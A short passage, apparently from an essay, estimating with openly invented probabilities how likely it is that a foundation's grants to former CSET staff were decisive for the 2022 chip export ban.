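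For the money to have been decisive, the policy must have needed these people and the people must have needed the money. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the chip ban of 2022 would not have happened without the former CSET staff, and, if so, a 40 percent chance that they would not have been in those posts without the foundation's grants. The chance that the money made the difference is then

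0.7 × 0.4 = 28 percent.

I made these numbers up. A reader who thinks the administration would never have found Khan or Buchanan without CSET would raise the second number. Raising it to 80 percent doubles the answer to 56 percent.
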